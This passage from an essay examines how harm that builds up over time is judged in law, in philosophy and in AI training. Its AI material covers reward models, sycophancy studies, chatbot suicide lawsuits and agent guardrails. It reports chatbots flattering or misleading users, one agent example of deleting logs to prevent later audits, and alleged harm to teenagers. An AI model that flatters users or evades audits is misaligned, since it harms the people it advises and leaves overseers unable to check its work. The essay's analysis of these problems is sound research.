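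Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans harmful manipulation, judged partly by comparison with the decision the person would have made without it. A regulator can act on a forecast of harm, before anyone has been hurt. Article 5 sets no time limit for the harm, and Recital 29, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret the Act, refers to "harms that may be accumulated over time". A provider therefore can't escape the ban just by showing that each conversation did little damage.

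The phrase appears in a sentence about exploiting vulnerable people, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines take a similar approach to manipulation in general. Their factors for judging whether harm is significant include cumulative effects, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

One example in the guidelines is a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may feel physical and psychological discomfort, but the Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm because it is temporary and the long-term benefit to their health outweighs it. The Commission therefore considers users' welfare over the whole period, including after the discomfort ends. This is an easy case because the benefits of quitting smoking are so well established. A company that upset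 its users for a speculative benefit would have a much weaker defence.

The adviser that reassured the baker would probably fall outside the ban. Her losses are small, and telling someone what she wants to hear isn't necessarily a purposefully manipulative technique. She would also struggle to claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers psychological harm only if the damage is medically recognised, so months of slightly worse life wouldn't count. For injuries that do qualify, the horizon is long. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

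In the United States, families have brought claims about gradual harm under ordinary product liability and negligence law. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies in 2024 after her fourteen-year-old son died by suicide. According to her complaint, he began using its chatbots in April 2023, was noticeably withdrawn by May or June, and died the following February. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those about the app's design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether ten months of conversations had caused his death.

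The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of his messages a week for self-harm in December 2024 and more than twenty a week by April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. If the figures are right, checks on single messages were detecting danger, but the clearest warning was the increase over four months, which could be seen only by looking across conversations. Proving causation is harder than showing such an increase, because a court has no control group.

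The first American statutes on companion chatbots mostly work on a much shorter timescale. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. Someone who talks to a companion for 50 minutes every evening will spend about 300 hours a year with it and never receive a three-hour reminder.

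California's legislators clearly had longer relationships in mind, since they defined a companion chatbot partly by its ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, which can make a product habit-forming, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those totals may show a trend across a service, but they won't show whether any one user is getting worse.

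SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A claimant whose condition worsened slowly over months can seek the fixed sum without putting a dollar amount on that harm, but she must still prove that the violation injured her.

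## Does adaptation cancel a harm or hide it?

Adaptation can end a harm or hide it, depending on what the person lost. If an injury cost her only her good mood, the harm ends when the mood returns, although the bad months still count. But someone who loses her hands still lacks them after she becomes content again, and her contentment makes the loss easier for other people to overlook.

People who think that adaptation cancels harm can argue from three premises:

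1. An act harms someone by leaving her with less welfare than she would otherwise have had.
2. Her welfare is how her life feels to her, or how satisfied she is with it.
3. Once she has adapted, she feels nearly as good, or is nearly as satisfied, as she would have been without the loss.

If all three claims are true, the lasting harm is small. Anyone who thinks the pianist who lost her hands remains badly off, however cheerful she becomes, must reject at least one of them.

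In the panel studies, the third premise is true of widowers after a few years, about half true of moderately disabled people, and false of men who stay unemployed. Even where it is true, it covers only the time after she has adapted, not the bad months or years before. The first two premises are harder to test, because no survey can settle what welfare and harm are.

### When people stop wanting what they can't have

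Amartya Sen rejected the second premise because people in lasting poverty often learn to expect little and to enjoy what little they get. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only about 2.5% of the widows did. Assigning doctors based on those answers would have favored the men, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

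The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a similar example in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but they didn't see this as something to protest about until a government programme encouraged them to. Nussbaum concludes that governments should look at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy, not only at how satisfied they are.

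Jon Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. In Elster's account, a person forms an adaptive preference by adjusting her wants to what is available without noticing, unlike someone who deliberately trains herself to want less or who learns from experience what she likes. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option becomes available. By contrast, a fox who had tasted the grapes and disliked them would still refuse them if he could reach them.

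People's feelings can adapt while their preferences stay the same. Colostomy patients, for example, grew more satisfied with life but still wanted their bowels to work normally again. Their case counts against the second premise without implying that their judgement was distorted.

Evaluators suspect that adaptation has distorted a person's judgment when the person also stops wanting what they lack. *Disability, Transition Costs, and the Things That Really Matter* (Ness and Barclay, 2023) quotes Rosie Jones, a comedian with cerebral palsy, who says she would never take a pill to make her able-bodied. An evaluator who puts this down to sour grapes can learn nothing from her testimony, because he would take unhappiness as proof that disability is bad, and he takes her happiness as proof that she has adapted.

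The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who is disabled, thinks this reasoning repeats an old mistake. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes (2016) points out that majorities have often dismissed what marginalised groups, such as gay people in the 1950s and transgender people in the 1980s, said about their own lives. The majorities were wrong, and their error did serious harm. Barnes accepts that disabled people can be wrong about their own lives, but she thinks that overriding their judgement requires very good reasons. She argues that having fewer options isn't a good enough reason, since nobody assumes that Ebenezer Scrooge has a better life than his clerk Bob Cratchit just because Scrooge has more opportunities.

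Barnes's argument seems to apply to the women in Nussbaum's example as well, since they too belonged to a group that others had long ignored. Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) helps to distinguish the cases. Khader treats a preference as suspect if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that work against her flourishing, and if she would probably give it up in better ones. Even then, the suspicion is a reason to talk with her and improve her options, not to overrule her. For example, a woman who eats last in her household may know that she is hungry and have decided that a quarrel would leave her worse off.

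The women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water once they saw that they could, which suggests that their earlier acceptance had been adaptive. Someone who became deaf as an adult has lived both with and without hearing, so an evaluator has much less reason to doubt her if she says she prefers her present life. So satisfaction isn't the whole of welfare, but the fact that someone has adapted is, alone, poor evidence that she is worse off than she thinks.

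### What counts as a harm

The first premise relies on the counterfactual account of harm, which compares a person's life with the one they would otherwise have had. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin rejects this comparison. In a 1999 paper, she imagines a rich man who has no way to contact the people on a neighbouring island and drops cubes of gold on them from a plane. One cube, worth $5 million, breaks an islander's arm. The islander agrees that he is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has still harmed him and is accountable for it.

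As Rabenberg (2015) explains in *Harm*, Shiffrin treats a harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A broken arm is such a condition no matter what else is in the islander's life, so his new wealth may compensate him for the harm but can't cancel it.

A defender of the counterfactual account can call the broken arm a partial harm that the gold outweighs, so the two sides disagree mainly about what a later benefit can justify. Shiffrin thinks we may injure someone without her consent to save her from something worse, as when a rescuer breaks an unconscious woman's arm while pulling her out of danger. Shiffrin doesn't think we may injure someone who is already safe just to improve her life.

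Adaptation can cancel a harm even on Shiffrin's account, as one of Rabenberg's examples shows. A brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence and also leaves her with average ambitions. She no longer wants anything that her mind can't manage, so her condition doesn't clash with her will. Yet she has surely been harmed. Accounts based on what people want therefore have the same problem as accounts based on how people feel.

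One could drop the will from the definition and say that a person suffers harm whenever she is in a bad condition. This would cover a man who is too depressed to want anything and whose arm someone breaks. But it still leaves out the genius, because average intelligence isn't a bad condition. It also has trouble with people whose condition improves but is still bad. Rabenberg imagines someone whose right arm has recently been torn off and who receives a new one by magic. The new arm hurts when she raises it and often goes numb. Having such an arm is a bad condition, but the magician hasn't harmed her by providing it.

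The counterfactual account handles both cases. A poor arm is better than no arm, and the genius has lost something compared with the life she would have had, provided that welfare includes more than satisfaction. The best way to resist the cancelling argument is therefore to keep its first premise and reject its second, counting abilities, relationships and projects as well as feelings. Shiffrin's islander raises the separate question of whether a good overall outcome gives anyone the right to bring it about.

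### Formulas that leave out the date

Computer scientists have turned the counterfactual account into formulas that an AI system could use. In *Counterfactual harm*, Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson compare $Y_a$, the outcome of an action, with $Y_{\bar a}$, the outcome that a default action would have had for the same person. If $U$ is the value of an outcome to that person, the expected harm is

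$$h=\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\;U(Y_{\bar a})-U(Y_a)\}\right].$$

The expected benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped, and benefit minus harm equals the ordinary gain in expected utility.

Richens, Beard and Thompson give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% survive. But half of those killed by the second treatment would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for the first. An agent that maximises only the survival rate has no preference between them. Richens, Beard and Thompson propose that agents maximise $U-\lambda h$, where $U$ is utility, $h$ is harm and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. With any $\lambda$ above zero, the agent chooses the first treatment.

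The formula compares outcomes person by person before averaging, so one person's gain can't cancel another's loss. This helps when people adapt unevenly. Suppose ten people suffer the same injury. Five years later, five are one point less satisfied than they would have been without it, and five are one point more satisfied. The average change is zero, but the expected harm is 0.5.

However, the formula doesn't give $Y$ a date, so whoever builds the model has to choose one. The STICH trial showed that the date can matter even when the outcome is survival. When people adapt, choosing a later date can reduce the calculated harm to zero. For the average widower in Clark and colleagues' study, the formula gives a harm of 1.02 points, relative to his usual level, if $Y$ is his satisfaction in the first year. If $Y$ is his satisfaction more than five years later, it gives no harm and a benefit of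 about 0.3.

The modeller also has to decide how much time one outcome covers. Suppose the default for the baker's adviser is to say nothing. If $Y$ is her total welfare over 26 weeks, the candid answer has a benefit of 14 and no harm. If the modeller instead applies the formula to each week and adds the results, the same answer has a benefit of 23 and a harm of 9. The net gain is 14 either way, but an agent given a harm penalty to make it cautious now scores the answer at $14-9\lambda$, so it would withhold bad news that is worth hearing once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.56.

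*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also defines harm using a single outcome variable, so it requires a similar choice. Adaptation can distort both that outcome and the default level of welfare. If a company measured satisfaction five years after an injury and set the default at the usual level for people with that injury, it would find no harm in the average case.

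*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with a case in which it matters little when harm is judged. The systems help an expert by offering a shortlist of possible answers. They do harm when the expert would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with their help. The user sets a limit on expected harm, and the method finds settings that stay below it. This works because each answer is either right or wrong, whereas nobody can judge the baker's advice that way on the day she gets it.

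### The cost of adapting

A score taken only after people have adapted leaves out what they went through while adapting. Barnes drew attention to this in *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), which defends the view that disability is a "mere difference" and doesn't by itself make someone worse off. Critics object that, if this were true, it would be permissible to disable people. Barnes replied that there are other reasons not to, since disabling someone usually means interfering in her life without her consent and also imposes transition costs, the disruption and distress of moving from one way of living to another. Barnes therefore argues that becoming disabled can be a serious harm even if being disabled is not.

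Ness and Barclay explain why the transition to a disability can be so hard. Someone who becomes deaf as an adult loses much of her access to her first language, and perhaps her career and hobbies, before she has gained anything from her new life. She has to learn sign language, which her family may not know. At first she also tends to think about what she has lost. They cite a study of 17 people with spinal cord injuries, who generally found the first seven months the hardest. Over four and a half years, five reported a consistently high quality of life, six coped well after a difficult start, and six had a low or unstable quality of life.

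Losing a disability can be hard too. Mike May lost his sight at age three and had an operation to restore it at 46. He found the first few months exhausting because he had so much visual information to take in.

Critics have looked for cases that Barnes's reasons don't cover. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu describe a bystander who could easily stop someone from unknowingly risking a serious disability but does nothing. He doesn't interfere with anyone, yet most people think he acts wrongly. Ness and Barclay answer that he has risked letting that person go through the transition to disability, which is a serious harm whatever the person's life is like afterwards. They also accept the uncomfortable consequence that they would see nothing wrong with disabling a consenting adult if a magic crystal ball could guarantee no transition costs and no other risks.

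Newborn babies are a harder case, as Ness and Barclay acknowledge. A baby has no career, language or hobbies to lose, so disabling her causes no early drop in welfare from a transition, and the verdict depends on how an evaluator values the life that follows. Ness and Barclay suggest other reasons against disabling a baby, such as the prejudice she would face, but they deny that doing so would always be wrong. *Is it Bad to Be Disabled?* also disputes Barnes's reply to the original objection. Transition costs probably explain only part of what is wrong with causing a disability.

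Some losses can outlast the transition. Ness and Barclay, drawing on the philosopher Dan Moller, point out that people care about their particular friends and projects, not only about the welfare they get from them. A keen hiker and birdwatcher might know that, if he became disabled, he would come to value wheelchair basketball and music even more. He can still reasonably want to keep the life he has. If an accident disables him, he will have lost what he was attached to even if his satisfaction fully recovers.

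### Does being glad later justify the act?

Some people go beyond contentment and say they are glad about what happened. This later endorsement can look like proof that the act was right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when people can rely on it. Expecting to be glad tomorrow that you worked on a paper instead of going to a film is a good reason to work. But a fourteen-year-old girl who wants to have a baby now can correctly predict that she will love her child and be glad she had him. Harman still thinks she should wait, because her life would go much better if she did.

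Harman thinks the young mother's gladness would be reasonable, because she would love a particular child. But she doesn't love him yet when she is deciding, so she can't use that reason in advance. If she waited until her twenties, she would love a different child and be glad she had waited, so predicting that she will be glad doesn't help her choose.

Comparing how glad a person would be after each choice doesn't show which choice is better. Harman describes a mother of four who knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had him, but would feel only mild approval if she sensibly decided against it.

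Harman also applies the argument to parents who decline a cochlear implant for their deaf baby and later love the deaf adult their child has become. Her verdict here assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which Barnes disputes. The teenage mother example supports the same general point without that assumption.

Harman thinks later endorsement is usually evidence that a choice was for the best, but not when the endorsement has the wrong explanation. It may come from misleading evidence, from a drug that makes someone happy with terrible decisions, from love for someone who exists only because of the choice, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. An evaluator therefore has to find out why someone approves, especially when the party that benefits from the approval could have shaped it, as a persuasive AI adviser might.

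In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes a problem people face before they choose. Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul compares choosing such an experience to deciding whether to become a vampire when all your friends who have done it say they love it. You can't imagine the life well enough to judge how much you would value it, and your friends may love it only because becoming vampires changed their preferences. Paul suggests basing the decision on whether you want to discover what the new life is like.

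Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that a woman can rationally choose whether to become a mother by relying on what others tell her about it. She discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they may treat being glad their children exist as evidence that parenthood was the better choice. An evaluator can reduce this problem by also questioning people who made the opposite choice, and by asking both groups about their health, work and friendships as well as any regrets.

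### A good life and an unwanted rescue

In 1973, a propane explosion in Texas severely burned Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old former Air Force pilot, over most of his body. He lost his hands and his eyes. He repeatedly asked to be allowed to die, and a psychiatrist judged him competent to decide, but his doctors continued the treatment, which he found agonising. Cowart later became a lawyer and said that he enjoyed his life, but he continued to argue that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment.

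These views are consistent, because "the outcome was good", "the treatment didn't harm him" and "the doctors were allowed to do it" are different claims. One such claim can be true while another is false, as also happens with the islander hit by gold and with Unruh's doctor, whose drug slows a dying patient's decline. *Can we harm and benefit in creating* (2004) gives a simpler case, a surgeon who causes pain by removing a swollen appendix but saves the patient from worse pain and death.

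| Act | Was the outcome good for the person? | Did the act harm the person? | Was it permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the appendix | Yes | It caused pain, but no harm overall | Yes |
| Slowing the dying patient's decline | No, she got worse | No, according to Unruh | Yes |
| Dropping gold on the islander | Yes, and he agrees | Not overall on the counterfactual account; yes on Shiffrin's | No, according to Shiffrin |
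| Treating Cowart | Yes, as he later saw it | Probably not overall on the counterfactual account; yes on Shiffrin's | No, according to Cowart |

The doctors' best defence is that Cowart was in terrible pain and couldn't foresee how far he would adapt. People often mispredict this, and death would have removed any chance of finding out. That is a good reason to tell a patient how others in his position have fared, and perhaps to ask him to wait, but a weaker reason to overrule a competent patient for months. A doctor may predict a patient's future happiness better than the patient can, but Cowart objected that the decision belonged to him.

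His later happiness is also limited evidence about the next patient. Patients who die after months of painful treatment can't say whether it was worth it, so a follow-up that interviewed only survivors would overestimate how often forced treatment turns out well.

If someone says a year later that she is glad, that is mainly evidence about the outcome. To learn whether she thinks the act was permissible, an evaluator has to ask separately whether the decision should have been hers. Even the American psychiatric patients who came to believe they had needed hospital treatment, for example, still felt they had been coerced.

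## How much of an action's aftermath does a reward model see?

A reward model usually gets no information about an action's aftermath. It scores an answer using only the prompt and the answer itself, so a later effect on the user counts only if the people who judged the training examples predicted it. Medical researchers can ask a patient a year later whether her treatment was right, but in ordinary RLHF nobody goes back to the user to ask how things turned out.

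### From a comparison to a reward

Developers train the reward model $r$ on raters' choices between two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$, such as the baker's question and accounts. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the formula that links its scores to those choices:

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

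If 70% of raters prefer the reassuring answer, the formula fits their choices when that answer scores about 0.85 higher than the candid one. If the raters instead saw how each answer had turned out after six months, and 80% preferred the candid one, the candid one would score about 1.39 higher. The method can therefore reflect late consequences if the raters know about them. But $r$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, so if two bakers ask the same question and get the same answer, that answer has the same score for both, even if they fare differently.

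Developers then train the language model against these scores. In theory, the best result is a model that gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\eta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and a smaller $\eta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from it. Suppose the original model gave the two answers equally often. With the 0.85-point gap, the trained model reassures the baker 84% of the time if $\eta$ is 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time if $\eta$ is 0.1. Real training only approximates this, but it shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a near-certainty in the model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that RLHF can amplify raters' biases in this way, and lists sycophancy among the possible results.

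A consequence that appears a week later could affect the rater's comparison of the answers if she predicts it or waits to see it. It could also affect the later stage, when developers adjust the language model, if the baker came back a month later with a new question that depended on the earlier advice. But Lambert explains that in standard RLHF the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the baker never returns during training with evidence that she underpriced her orders.

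### Text, forecasts and checked results

How much of an action's aftermath a reward reflects depends on what information the judge had. Some raters judge only the visible text. They can still mark down the reassuring answer for never mentioning the prices, without predicting anything about the baker's life. A short horizon therefore doesn't always produce a bad ranking, but it does when the harmful answer also reads better.

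Other ratings depend on a forecast. A rater may prefer the candid answer because she expects the reassuring one to cost the baker money. In MONA, the overseer supplies this kind of judgement by design. The evaluation horizon then extends as far as the rater thinks ahead, but her forecasting mistakes also affect the reward. People often expect others to recover from bad news more slowly than they do, so even a kind and conscientious rater might favour reassurance too often.

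For some tasks, developers can replace the rating with a check of the result. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) does this in one search task, where the agent gets a reward of 1 if its answer exactly matches the correct one, and otherwise another model judges whether it is right. Nobody has to forecast anything, but the time horizon ends at the check, so a program that passes its tests today and fails next month still gets the full reward. An adviser trained this way might learn to calculate the baker's costs correctly, but the reward would not depend on whether she raised her prices.

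### Giving credit for a late result

Developers could wait longer before giving the reward, but they would then have to work out which of many earlier actions deserved it. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it exists even within a single answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that treating the whole response as one action with one reward makes the feedback sparse, since a single number covers hundreds of words.

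Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, give the example of an agent told to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent finds the plate, picks it up and puts it away dirty. Its only reward is 1 if it completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so the whole attempt scores 0, even though it was right to find the plate.

A common remedy is to train a second model, the critic, to estimate the chance of eventual success from each situation. The credit for each step is the change in that estimate. If finding the plate raised the chance from 40% to 60%, that step would get a credit of +0.2. If the agent then put the plate away dirty, reducing the chance to zero, that step would get −0.6. Gao and colleagues also have another model predict what would happen after actions the agent considered but didn't take, so that the critic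 can score those too. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, this raised the success rate from 63.5% to 87.5%.

The critic ranked pairs of actions much more accurately when their chances of success differed widely. The researchers estimated those chances for 195 pairs by playing on from each action, and the critic ranked only 57% of the pairs correctly. But it ranked 11 of the 12 pairs correctly when one action led to success in all three continuations and the other in none. Two other methods from 2026, *RELACE* and *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, assign credit by reassessing each recorded step in light of what followed.

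The baker's case is much harder, because nobody can replay her life from the same Monday with a different answer. Her income in week 26 depends on the adviser, her sister, the price of butter and everything else she has asked the adviser since. In the earlier figures, her welfare that week differs by 1.5 points between the two answers. If other events make people's weekly welfare vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, developers would need about 175 users for each answer to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. They would also have to assign the answers at random, since people who receive candid answers may differ from those who don't. A reward model can pool evidence from similar prompts, so it wouldn't need that many users for every question, but one user's outcome would still be very weak evidence about one answer.

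### Models that score predicted consequences

Several systems from 2026 predict an action's outcome before the agent acts. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail, a system that reviews an agent's proposed actions and can stop them. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project changes the version of Python that the rest of the computer relies on. This fixes the immediate problem but breaks other programs. For each proposed action, SafePred uses a language model to describe the next screen and to forecast, in words, how the action will affect the rest of the task. It then checks both predictions against written safety policies.

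On tasks with delayed risks, the agent complied with the policies 93% of the time without a guardrail and 100% of the time with SafePred. When Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's long-term forecast, compliance fell back to 93%. The percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, so the difference is about three tasks, and a language model judged compliance. SafePred's horizon also ends with the task. Chen and colleagues mention an agent that prevents later audits by deleting logs, but an audit would normally happen after the task. SafePred would probably catch the deletion only if a policy already prohibited it.

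*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter horizon, although it also describes the risks as "long-horizon". It trains a small model to recognise actions that lead up to a hazard, such as moving a confidential file into a folder that the agent later shares publicly. The risk label is 1 for an action one step before the hazard, 0.51 for two steps before, 0.26 for three steps before, and 0 for anything earlier. This amounts to a discount factor of about 0.51 per step with a cutoff after three steps.

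With a three-step horizon, the system intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs on the kind of data Lin and colleagues used to train it. On another benchmark, which consists mainly of immediate hazards, it did so in 34.8%. The researchers tried horizons of two and three steps and chose three because it gave better early warning without many more false alarms.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a model that predicts, before an agent acts, what reward the action will bring, and that learns from the results of earlier actions. *ReLiveGym* (2026) uses a longer horizon, testing agents on weeks of replayed events. After each simulated day, one of its methods gives the agent a record of what it had committed to and how things turned out.

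The outcomes in this work are mostly completed tasks, broken rules and leaked data, which a computer can often record. To score the baker's answer in the same way, a model would have to predict her income and her mood months ahead. Companies could train such a model only if they had followed many users for months.

### What users approve of

Without such data, a developer might rely on user ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how those ratings relate to a possible longer-term harm, the loss of control over one's own beliefs and choices. The study used other AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could give a user false beliefs, replace her value judgements with the AI's, or lead her to act against her own values.

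Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. For example, some had sent a partner a message written by the AI and regretted it at once.

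Sharma and colleagues studied approval by classifying a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up ratings with the average for the whole sample.

| What the AI could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
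| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

People who had come to regret an action or judgement gave lower ratings, while people who had adopted a false belief gave higher ones, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and someone who regrets taking the AI's advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. They recognised a false belief partly by the user's enthusiasm for it. The table still helps show what ratings can record. A user can give a lower rating because of an unwelcome consequence if she notices it, blames the AI and returns to the conversation, but she can't do so because of a false belief she never discovers.

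The higher approval for conversations with mere potential is harder to interpret. A thumbs up applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may not be typical. Satisfied users may also talk for longer, which gives a classifier more text to flag. Sharma and colleagues could read only single conversations, so they couldn't follow anyone from one to the next. They also accept that some users may want to hand over certain decisions. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message may be glad of it a year later.

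Developers don't have to train directly on thumbs ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard reward model, which they call a preference model. It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers generated 3,600 conversations in which a user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking the AI to confirm a claim or make a decision. They kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and another model judged which were disempowering.

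The test, best-of-N sampling, selects the answer that the reward model scores highest out of N candidates. If half the answers to a prompt are disempowering, a reward model that always scored them below the others would select one only when all N candidates were disempowering, which happens about 6% of the time when N is 4 and almost never when N is 32. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, it would select a disempowering answer half the time, whatever N was. The standard reward model was much closer to the second case. The share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell substantially as N increased.

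This is better than the thumbs data suggests, since the reward model didn't clearly favour disempowering answers. But it often selected one when an alternative was available. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The judge was also unreliable, sometimes classifying near-identical answers differently or accepting an answer because it added a phrase such as "but you know best" to the same advice.

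### The case for a longer horizon

Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that the problem is general. They use "alignment myopia" to mean focusing on what users prefer at the moment and paying too little attention to what follows. In evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and identity, they find immediate benefits that users can easily express in a rating and possible costs that build up over many conversations. In a year-long study they cite, cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. These doctors could have given each answer a good rating while becoming less able to check it.

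That example supports the claim that ratings miss slow effects. It is weaker evidence that short-horizon training causes those effects, because the specialists might have lost the same skills with an AI trained another way. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training is only one of several causes.

They also draw a warning from recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on video and shopping sites. Early versions maximised clicks. Later ones mostly measured long-term value by whether people kept using the service. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that computes a weighted sum of predicted immediate engagement and predicted later rewards. Its developers choose the weights so that retention improves while immediate engagement stays level. Measuring retention extends the time horizon, but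 a person who wants to stop using the service and can't still counts as a success.

Denton and colleagues therefore want developers to measure well-being itself, though they acknowledge that this is difficult. Diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run for millions of people, other influences on users' lives make it hard to attribute a change to the AI, and the results tend to arrive after developers have finished the model. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what a good life is, and what is good for one user may harm others. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace users' preferences with a fixed idea of welfare. They ask developers to state whose welfare they are promoting, over what horizon and by which values, but don't say how to weigh the answers against each other.

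Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose more specifically that companies keep the ordinary assistant unchanged, since immediate preferences work well enough for coding or summarising, and offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. A user could ask the AI to act as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the AI disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and she could overrule it.

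Their main example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's ambiguous messages are a sign of romantic interest. Telling him that the other person is probably just busy is a reasonable answer once. Repeated for weeks, it may keep him from facing the truth, but no rating of a single answer would penalise it. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could, in order of cost:

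- **Markers in each answer.** Judges could check for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as whether an answer helps the user tolerate uncertainty. This is cheap, but researchers would first have to show that the markers predict how people fare.
- **Predicted outcomes.** A model could estimate from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out, much as Gao and colleagues' critic does for household tasks.
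- **Comparisons of whole conversations.** Judges could prefer conversations that led to less regret or more clarity. This avoids having to credit each answer separately, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

Developers who use predicted outcomes can reward each turn by the change in the prediction. The standard version sets the prediction to zero once the conversation ends, so without discounting, these extra rewards add up to the same total for every conversation with the same starting point. They give the model earlier feedback without changing which conversation is best. Anderson and colleagues point out that this helps with credit assignment but doesn't settle what a good outcome is.

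Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users how they are doing days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the AI and later, if the measures prove valid, to train it. One of the questionnaires they mention asks about satisfaction with life, which is subject to the same problems of adaptation and response shift. Even a sound measure would miss people who don't reply. Anderson and colleagues agree that follow-ups can be biased and could lead to intrusive data collection, but answer that companies already train on substitutes such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and nobody audits. This is a good argument for collecting better data, but it doesn't show that the data would be good enough to train on.

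They also take the charge of paternalism seriously. Letting users choose the mode answers much of it, because an adviser that challenges someone who asked to be challenged isn't imposing its values in the same way. They concede that default settings, labels and menu design can still steer people. Choice also has a drawback, since the people who most want reassurance may be the least likely to choose a coach. The baker might choose one a week before she plans to ask about her business, when she still wants a candid opinion, and switch it off on Monday.

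## What happens to AI users over weeks rather than minutes?

Over weeks, a warm AI tends to become less appealing, and some small negative effects appear. Few trials clearly show an AI that seemed good for people at first turning out to be bad for them. More often, an early difference disappears, and in one trial of an app built to improve well-being, the benefits grew. The longest of these trials lasted six weeks.

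### A month with a friendlier AI

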